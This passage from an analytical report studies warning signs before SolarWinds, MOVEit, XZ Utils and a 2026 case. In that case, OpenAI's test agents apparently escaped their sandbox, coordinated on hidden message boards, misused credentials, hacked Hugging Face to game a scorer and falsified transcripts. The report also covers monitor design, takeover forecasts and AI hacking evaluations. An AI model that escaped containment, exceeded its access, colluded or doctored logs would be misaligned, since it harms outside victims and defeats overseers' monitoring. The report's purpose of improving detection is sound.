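Investigators then went back through the victims' server logs. Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) describes similar activity between 6 and 18 July 2021, when someone sent commands to MOVEit servers and learned which organisations they belonged to. The commands were spread out over time, which suggests a person was typing them. The activity resumed for about two hours on 27 April 2022 and reached two organisations within 24 seconds, so the attackers had probably automated it by then. They repeated it for 20 hours on 15 and 16 May 2023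 and for less than 22 minutes on 22 May.

Kroll concluded with high confidence that the exploit already existed in July 2021, but the evidence for that date is a little weaker than the conclusion. One of its investigators told Urgent Communications, in *Cl0P gang sat on exploit for MOVEit flaw for nearly two years*, that the activity logged in July 2021 was consistent with the first stage of a multi-stage attack. The logs therefore show that someone could identify a server's owner in 2021, but not that they could steal its files, although that is a reasonable inference.

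None of the victims appears to have noticed the tests. Servers on the public internet get strange requests all day, and nobody outside the group knew that these mattered.

In February 2023 Clop attacked GoAnywhere, another file-transfer product, and reports on that attack listed internet addresses the group had used. These were numerically close to the addresses used in the MOVEit tests of April 2022. After the reports came out, a MOVEit customer could have found the tests by searching old logs for the whole surrounding range of addresses. But unrelated customers of one hosting company often have neighbouring addresses, so a match would have justified little more than a closer look.

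Clop's habits were a better public sign. It had also exploited four flaws in Accellion's file-transfer software in late 2020, and Narang, in *MOVEit linked to Clop ransomware gang*, called its role in the MOVEit theft unsurprising for that reason. Narang wrote this after the theft, but the earlier attacks were already public. In March 2023 a forecaster could have predicted that Clop would probably use a zero-day in another file-transfer product within a year. That forecast would have been right, and even without naming the product or the date, it would have given makers of such products a reason to look for flaws.

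Nine months passed between the manual tests and the automated ones, and AI agents could probably shorten that stage a great deal. Clop may have chosen to wait the next 13 months, since Kroll thinks it had both exploits ready and decided to attack GoAnywhere first. A group that uses AI could make the same choice, so some attacks may still have long lead times even if building them takes only days.

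### XZ Utils, 2022 to 2024

XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Its official releases from late February and 9 March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have compromised SSH, the standard way to log in to a Linux machine remotely. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that anyone who looked only at the project's public source code would have seen nothing wrong, because the attacker had disguised most of the malicious code as test files and only the packaged releases activated it.

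The first sign of the XZ Utils backdoor was social pressure on Lasse Collin, who had maintained the project almost alone for years. In the spring of 2022, people with hardly any other presence online complained on its public mailing list about slow progress and urged him to hand over to someone else. Collin answered that this was an unpaid hobby project and that his capacity was limited. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had been sending in useful changes since 2021, gradually took over much of the work and later produced the releases that contained the backdoor. Anyone could read the messages, but impatient users and helpful volunteers are both common in free software, so the complaints looked suspicious only once people knew about the backdoor.

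A half-second delay exposed the backdoor in XZ. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing over several weeks that logins on some test systems used too much processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the compromised version of XZ and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund, who was not a security researcher, first suspected that someone had compromised Debian, the version of Linux on those systems, and then traced the fault to XZ. He published the finding on 29 March.

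The tainted version also caused errors and crashes on some other systems. The person who had added the malicious files discussed these problems on mailing lists and released "fixes" for them, so the attacker supplied an innocent explanation for them. Freund thought someone might have broken into that person's computer, but considered direct involvement more likely. Most Linux distributions that had adopted the new releases had put them only into test versions, so the case was a near miss.

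### Fragments held by different organisations

Each lead time in the table ends at the event given in the last column, which is the first backdoored release, the public disclosure, the mass theft or Freund's post.

| Case | Sign | Holder | What the holder concluded | Lead time lost (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Test code in an update, October 2019 | SolarWinds and its customers | Nothing, because nobody noticed | 112–142 to the first backdoored release |
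| | Odd traffic from an Orion server, late May 2020 | Justice Department and the firms involved | No vulnerability found | About 200 to disclosure |
| | Break-in through Orion, June and July 2020 | Volexity and a think tank | Probably that a known intruder was back | 135–195 to disclosure |
| | Second customer report, November 2020 | SolarWinds | No backdoor found | 13–42 to disclosure |
| MOVEit | Manual tests, July 2021 | MOVEit customers | Nothing, because nobody noticed | 678–690 to the theft |
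| | Automated tests, April 2022 | MOVEit customers | Nothing, because nobody noticed | 395 to the theft |
| | Further tests, 15 to 22 May 2023 | MOVEit customers | Nothing, because nobody noticed | 5–12 to the theft |
| XZ Utils | Pressure on the maintainer, spring 2022 | Collin and readers of the mailing list | Impatient users and a helpful volunteer | About 700 to Freund's post |
| | Errors and crashes, from late February 2024 | Linux developers | Ordinary bugs | About 35 to Freund's post |

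The earliest signs were also the least informative on their own. The July 2021 tests would have given MOVEit's vendor almost two years to find the flaw, but they left only a few odd lines in each customer's log.

Each organisation that held evidence also had a sensible reason to stop looking. The Justice Department needed to know whether its own network was safe, and Volexity had to get an intruder out of a client's network. Neither was responsible for checking whether other Orion users were seeing something similar. Rules requiring organisations to share such reports might help, but only if the recipient can tell which reports are related.

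XZ Utils is the only one of the three cases in which someone stopped the attack before it did much harm, and in that case one person had two of the fragments of evidence. Freund had seen both the memory errors and a half-second delay in logins, which most organisations would never investigate, and he had the skill and patience to find out whether the two were connected.

### Why more data doesn't solve the problem

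*Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, examines a similar failure. Before Japan attacked the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves, but the attack still came as a surprise. Wohlstetter distinguishes signals, which point to the coming event, from noise, which points elsewhere. After the event, she wrote, a signal is "always crystal clear" (quoted by History News Network), but in 1941 the signals were mixed with noise, some of which suggested an attack on the Panama Canal.

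Collecting more data adds noise as well as signal. Suppose that 1,000 organisations report every unexplained event on their networks to a central body, which receives 5,000 innocent reports a month about 500 products, an average of ten per product. Three reports from a real campaign then raise Orion's total from ten to 13. If the innocent reports fall at random, about 100 other products will also have at least 13 that month. If twice as many organisations report, Orion has 26 reports against an average of 20, and more than 50 other products still have at least as many.

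Counting a narrower type of report works much better. If the body counts only reports of a product contacting an outside system that nobody recognises, and one innocent report in 100 is of this kind, then three such reports about the same product in one month would occur by chance only about once a year across all 500 products. These figures are invented, and real noise is less random, since one faulty update can cause many reports at once. But the improvement comes entirely from knowing what to look for, because the number of organisations reporting stays the same.

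Someone has to think of an attack before they can look for signs of it. Suspecting a tampered update in 2020 did not take unusual foresight, because NotPetya had spread through one three years earlier. But the attacks people think of depend on where they work. The profile *Roberta Mary (Morgan) Wohlstetter (born 1912)* summarises a later history of intelligence failures at the CIA, which argues that an analytic unit's culture and identity shape the hypotheses it uses to sort signals from noise. For example, software engineers will tend to look for bugs, and incident responders for an intruder they already know. A watch could counter this by writing a list of attacks it considers possible and asking people from outside the team to add to it.

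Related signals are another complication. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises: Pearl Harbor Revisited* treats the analyst's problem as a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more, and allows for signals that aren't independent. If the Justice Department, Microsoft and Mandiant had each reported the traffic from that one Orion server, a careless analyst could have counted their reports as three pieces of evidence instead of one.

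### When there is no usable sign

All of this may be too optimistic, because there is good evidence that the best attackers leave nothing anyone could use in time. Volexity found that Dark Halo had once gone undetected in the think tank's network for several years. Partly for that reason, DomainTools judged with medium confidence that intrusions linked to the SolarWinds campaign began before October 2019, earlier than the first sign in the table. A more efficient backdoor in XZ Utils might not have slowed logins enough for Freund to notice.

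Selection bias is also worse here than with worms, because the table can't include attacks that nobody discovered. So no one can calculate a true hit rate for covert intrusions, and a quiet month is only weak evidence that no intrusion is under way.

However, an attack that stops work at thousands of organisations can't stay hidden. Only the preparation is covert, as it was with NotPetya. People monitoring for attacks may not be able to see the preparation, but they can still measure how much damage would follow. They can estimate how many organisations install each supplier's updates automatically, and identify which widely used free software depends on one tired volunteer. This information can't predict when an attack will come, but it helps show where a single hidden change could reach thousands of organisations.

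Defenders can also look for tampering without knowing anything about the attacker. The XZ releases differed from the public source code, so a routine comparison of the two could have raised questions in February 2024. Such checks also produce false alarms, because released packages often contain harmless files that the public source doesn't.

Old records become useful as soon as investigators can explain one piece of an intrusion. Kroll could date the first MOVEit tests only because some clients still had logs from almost two years earlier. On the day of Freund's post, Ivan Delalande pointed out on the same mailing list that the person behind the XZ changes had also been involved in recent proposals for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and hoped these would get extra scrutiny. A watch should keep searchable records of its unsolved cases, including the date, the product,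 what people saw and why they stopped investigating. If the Justice Department's case from May 2020 had been in such a file, investigators could have reopened it after Volexity's report of a break-in through Orion that summer, about five months before the public disclosure.

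## Learning from the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In the SolarWinds and MOVEit cases, each organisation held only a fragment of the evidence. When OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one company held most of it. OpenAI had designed the test environment to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. From 11 to 13 July, the agents moved through the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

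Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were looking for a way to get a passing mark anyway. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

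### Nine weeks of signs

OpenAI published a technical report in August with dates for the events that led up to the break-in. The lead times below are counted from each event to 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date | Sign | Who noticed at the time | Lead time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet and fails | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | 64 |
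| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | 60 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | An internal team, at about this time | 46 |
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep | On-call responders | 14 |
| 5 July | Alert after an outage that began late on 4 July | Incident responders | 6 |

On 8 May an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It kept looking for a workaround and attacked the package server, an internal service that supplied agents with software, but the attack failed. For this to serve as a warning, OpenAI would have needed a monitor on its training runs that flagged any attempt to cross the network boundary, and someone assigned to read the results. Even then the warning would have been weak. OpenAI says reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended,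 is present in all current leading models, so failed attempts like this may be common.

On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a message asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the message the next day, and a message board grew from it. The agents were using credentials that OpenAI had given them, so a security tool that looked for break-ins would have found nothing. A simpler rule that flagged any message between agents in separate runs would have worked better. Such agents have no reason to write to each other, so the expected number of messages is zero. Few indicators have such a clear threshold, and false alarms should be rare.

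By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the package server. At about the same time an internal team saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team concluded or whom it told. The company seems to have lacked an agreed severity scale and a requirement to report such observations to security staff. It has since begun to set up both.

Training continued, and on 11 June OpenAI began to train the highly persistent model, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. This model had access to earlier agents' messages, and a month later it drove most of the attack. The message board was therefore a possible cause of the break-in as well as a sign of it. If someone had acted in May, OpenAI might have ended up with both a better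 barrier and a different model.

The alert of 27 June was for a port sweep, a search for machines on a network that accept connections. Agents had gained administrator control of the package server the day before. Responders traced the sweep to the hacking test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain that advice, but a plausible reason is that hacking is expected in a hacking test, so the sweep looked normal. A useful rule would be to stop the run if an agent attacks anything other than the system assigned to it, regardless of the style of the activity.

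A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and took it down. This time responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and told the vendor about the flaw the next day. This was a quick and thorough response to a software flaw. But eight days after responders had identified the message board, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about it or understand its importance.

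OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again, and they went on to find other flaws in the same server. The company had treated the earlier flaw as the problem, but the agents' persistence in looking for flaws was at least as important. OpenAI should also have checked the agents' behaviour before fully resuming the tests, for example by first running a few dozen under close watch instead of launching tens of thousands.

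### How much warning there really was

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but it doesn't say which. The test proposed for the older worms helps sort them. It accepts a sign only if, before the event, someone recorded both the sign and what it meant.

The signs of 8 and 12 May fail that test, because OpenAI appears to have reconstructed them afterwards. Someone saw the internet access in late May, but there is no published record of what they thought it meant. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July are the strongest signs. People recorded and investigated them, but reached a conclusion that was wrong in the same way as ESET's reading of the XData attack before NotPetya. Counting from the first alert, OpenAI had 14 days of warning that it demonstrably noticed. It had perhaps 46 days counting from the internet access in late May, and 64 only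 in principle, counting from 8 May.

These lead times also depend on what counts as the first break-in. On 9 July, agents ran code inside an outside customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company. If that was the first break-in, every lead time is two days shorter, and the 5 July alert came only four days before it.

On 13 May an agent looked for a missing file by using, without authorisation, a Hugging Face user's credential that was already exposed on the internet. On 26 May other agents used exposed credentials, also without authorisation, to create a repository on Hugging Face and publish files there. The failed attempt of 8 May came five days before the first misuse of an outsider's credential on 13 May, the first message came one day before it, and everything else in the table came too late to give warning.

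OpenAI says the activity of 26 May took place in unrelated research work, and that it has no evidence of a connection to the July break-in. That may well be true, but a leading indicator doesn't have to cause the event it predicts. Agents from the same company had misused credentials on the same platform 46 days before the break-in, and anyone estimating the chance of a worse incident at Hugging Face would have wanted to know that.

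The date of the earliest known sign also moved back as more information came out. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. In early August its researchers added that agents had compromised the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's August report dates the first stray file that agents wrote to the package server to 20 April, 82 days before the break-in. In September, Moon's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for distributing software, in May. OpenAI's August timeline does not include that attack. A forecaster who studied the case in July would have concluded that such incidents give almost no warning, but the evidence available by September would have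 led them to the opposite conclusion.

### The victim noticed before the developer

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the discovery of the break-in on 19 July, eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face. The alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face, and the company describes that attack as separate from the chain of events that led to the break-in. If those agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the discovery might have taken longer.

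On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion at Hugging Face had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had by then gone to the FBI, The Decoder reports. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, so the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

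Hugging Face was faster, locking the remaining agents out on 13 July, two days after they got in. Its detection system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company recognised that an autonomous system was behind the attack but couldn't tell which model it used. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

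Hugging Face knew about the attack a week before OpenAI did, although in theory an AI company should see an accidental attack by its own agents most clearly, because it has the logs. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described the attacker as an AI agent system. If every large AI developer had searched its own records that day for unexpected traffic to Hugging Face, OpenAI could have found the connection four days sooner. A monitoring body could, with little effort, routinely ask developers to run such a search after any attack that appears autonomous.

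### Would better monitoring have caught it?

Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI system checks other models' written reasoning and actions for misbehaviour. The company claims its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

This is believable because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to cheat, and the new message boards were active about two and a half days before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI revised the monitor after the incident, so this incident is an easier test than a new one would be. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate.

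The alerts worked on 27 June and 5 July, and people looked into them, so a lack of alerts wasn't the main problem either. A change to the default may matter more than the monitor. In June, the test continued unless the on-call staff found a reason to stop it. Now, when the most serious alerts page staff, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't.

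A warning of more than a day is also much shorter than the 14 days the June alert offered. It would be long enough to stop a test that OpenAI controls, if someone has the authority to do so at any hour, but far too short for thousands of outside organisations to install a patch.

### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues are the only outsiders known to have examined the agents' full reasoning. Their work supports OpenAI's account of the attack itself, but offers much less support for its account of the early signs. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation didn't cover the events of May, OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the alerts. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. The first half of the table above is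 therefore based only on OpenAI's own account.

The investigators spent six days on site over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

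The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one investigator jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation".

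About 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. All the examples they found were small and obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read their transcripts. But almost every sign in the table relies on logs, and if agents can alter them, a log that shows nothing unusual is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed changed the records that its graders and monitors ultimately see, yet Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts. The two statements may refer to different records, and it would be worth finding out whether they do.

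The attack also grew quickly. Early on 11 July, when an agent first found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part. Within hours, more than 90% were. Monitoring that raises the alarm only once an attack is large would have had less than a day to work.

Chance probably limited the damage, so the damage is a poor guide to how much harm the agents could have done. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended their runs. Activity had already fallen by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

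### Traces on public websites

Anyone could have seen some of the evidence. OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a mostly dormant German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, including tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. The researchers think the agents' task allowed them to read the internet but not write to it. Activity on the wiki collapsed a day after OpenAI found out, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident and says it is working on a framework for when and how to share such cases.

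People found more traces once they knew what to look for. Within hours of the first press report on the wiki, volunteers began finding other sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On 11 September the founders of a small software company learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched for related traces and came across public records of the Hugging Face attack, which they and several colleagues describe in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. The records had been online for more than two months. Hugging Face confirmed that they matched its own investigation, but it hadn't known about that particular collection.

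As with the odd lines in MOVEit customers' logs, the evidence was easy to find, but nobody had a reason to search for it. Unlike those lines, thousands of edits to a dormant wiki are strange even to someone who has never heard of rogue agents. But the people who run a small site may not know whom to tell, and a single public address for such reports would cost little.

### Counting near misses inside AI companies

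Similar incidents had happened at other companies before the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. METR gathered them for an assessment in February and March 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic took part in the assessment, according to the podcaster Wiblin.

METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid notice). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have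 caught them all.

The 44 cases can't be used to calculate how often incidents happen, because there is no known total to divide them by. METR drew 18 from its own tests, where it picked the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on just three models. Companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes, and a company that reported nothing would look safe in this count. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

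The severity scores are more useful than the total. In the spring, the recorded incidents involved single agents that cheated, sometimes lied about it and left the evidence in place. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days, attacked an outside company and falsified parts of their transcripts. Tracking the worst case in each quarter would have shown a large jump, but only when the break-in happened, which is too late for a leading indicator. The jump is still relevant to predicting future incidents.

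OpenAI's own records contained an earlier signal. After the incident, the company searched the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, had risen sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had also increased, partly because training sometimes rewarded them. Counting serious cases separately would have revealed a clear trend that was not visible in the total number of unauthorised messages.

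Some of the danger could be measured before the test began. Across many attempts, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board. The share of unsolved tasks and the length of the runs are therefore like the number of unpatched machines before a worm spreads. A company can use them to identify the tests most likely to produce an incident, and it can reduce both.

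A workable indicator combining these lessons could be the number of runs, per million, in which an agent gains access that nobody granted it or contacts agents in other runs. The data would come from each developer's monitoring logs, and an outside auditor would check how the developer counts cases. Any case that involves an outside organisation could trigger an alarm, as could a doubling of serious cases between two stages of training. These thresholds are guesses. Setting them properly requires the false-alarm rate, which means counting the training runs in which serious cases rose and no break-in followed. OpenAI has reviewed millions of runs and could probably work out this rate, but outsiders can't.

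### How alarming was it?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had helped to lead METR's assessment earlier in the year and was as well placed as almost anyone to guess what had happened. She has since listed five things she got wrong. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, but found more than a thousand working together. She had thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" might be garbled, but the agents had several message boards. She had expected the agents to be stealing the answers to the test, but they already had a way to generate the answers and wanted to fool the scorer. She was also surprised by how readily agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and by how much effort they put into altering their transcripts.

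Cotra is an expert, yet she badly misjudged the number of agents when she formed her first impression from OpenAI's initial public statement. Forecasters and monitoring bodies often have to work from such statements, so they should leave wide margins of error around anything they infer from a company's first account of an incident.

Her overall personal view is more contentious. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She also doubts there will be another warning this clear, since later agents may hide better.

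Nobody has defined the scale behind "more than halfway", so a forecaster shouldn't convert the phrase into a probability. The prediction about hidden operations is more useful because it has a date, although people would still have to agree on a test for it. It also differs from METR's earlier judgment, on its page about the 44 incidents, that agents were well short of being able to keep such an operation going against a determined effort to shut it down. The main dispute is about motive. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found that the reasoning they examined about altering transcripts was aimed at the scorer, not at people. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have used the same abilities against human investigators.

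OpenAI makes a different objection, that the incident is weak evidence about its products. It had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. In a new test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to attack outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

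This claim is persuasive for people who use ChatGPT at work, but less reassuring about large incidents. A hundredfold reduction applied to 700 agents still leaves seven. That calculation is crude, but the attack on Hugging Face began with one agent's discovery, which hundreds of others copied. AI companies will also keep testing their strongest models with safeguards off to find out what the models can do, so those tests need the closest monitoring. Criminals have no reason to instruct their agents to stay within bounds, and OpenAI expects them to use groups of cooperating agents in attacks more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face.

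## Reading tests of AI hacking ability

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability. Developers and governments run many such tests. The scores are an obvious candidate leading indicator because they come with numbers and dates, and because a model must be able to carry out an attack before it can cause an incident. Many of the most detailed public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023.

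### From single skills to whole networks

AISI's simplest tests each cover one skill, such as attacking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. In a typical test, the model proves it got in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI designed the lowest level for people with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the highest for experts with at least ten years' experience.

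No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch gives 68.6% for the same model and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8-point gap between the two models in Digital Watch's figures, so the models' ranking may not mean much.

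A time horizon converts such results into a length of task. AISI first assigns each task the time a human expert would need, which it measured with real experts for more than a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and works out how long a task can be before the model's success rate drops below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The model may not be able to do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes, because models fail at some tasks that take people little time and easily finish others that people find hard.

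Real attacks take many steps in a row, on many machines, so AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to reach a protected database and take the data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

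AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. That is two and a half eight-hour days, consistent with AISI's looser description of such attacks as "days of work". Because the 20 hours is an estimate rather than a measured time, a forecast shouldn't depend on whether the true figure is 15 hours or 30.

AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", covers operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle industrial equipment.

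| Result reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None | 16 of 32 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Not given |
| By July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given |
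| By July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Not given |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | Not given |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Not given |

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers added stronger security controls and, unlike in the two earlier ranges, left no weak route for the model to find. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while that of GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, took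 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest single run.

The two models also solved Zero Energy in a new way, by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues had found that models usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they couldn't fix their mistakes or change their approach. A forecast based on that weakness would have been obsolete within ten months.

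These results are less precise than they look because they come from small numbers of runs. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval), so GPT-5.5's two results don't contradict each other. Even 12 successes in 12 runs only show that the true rate is probably above 74%. Each score also applies to only one version of a model, and a later version under the same name can do much better, as happened with Mythos Preview.

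### What faster doubling does to lead time

AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

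The projected time horizon t months from now is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the current time horizon and d is the doubling time in months.

| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over 12 months | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Growth over 18 months | 4.8-fold | 14-fold |
| Time for a tenfold rise | 27 months | 16 months |

Suppose a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its oldest computers. In that time, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow about fivefold on the November estimate and 14-fold on the February estimate. Or suppose a ministry plans to act when the time horizon reaches a tenth of some dangerous level. The revision cuts its lead time from 27 months to 16. To keep 27 months, it would have to act at about a fiftieth of that level.

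Even the faster estimate was too slow. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. A thirtyfold rise to eight hours would take 39 months at the older rate and 23 at the newer one. Mythos Preview, announced a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, under the same token limit. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model at hacking when it came out, so this comparison exaggerates the error. But even if the best model that month had a time horizon four times as long, reaching eight hours would have taken about 14 months at the newer rate.

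The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust as a description of the past. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software engineering, a related but broader skill, imply 4.2 months over the same period. However, each curve is based on few models, and the tests used to extend it are running out of hard tasks.

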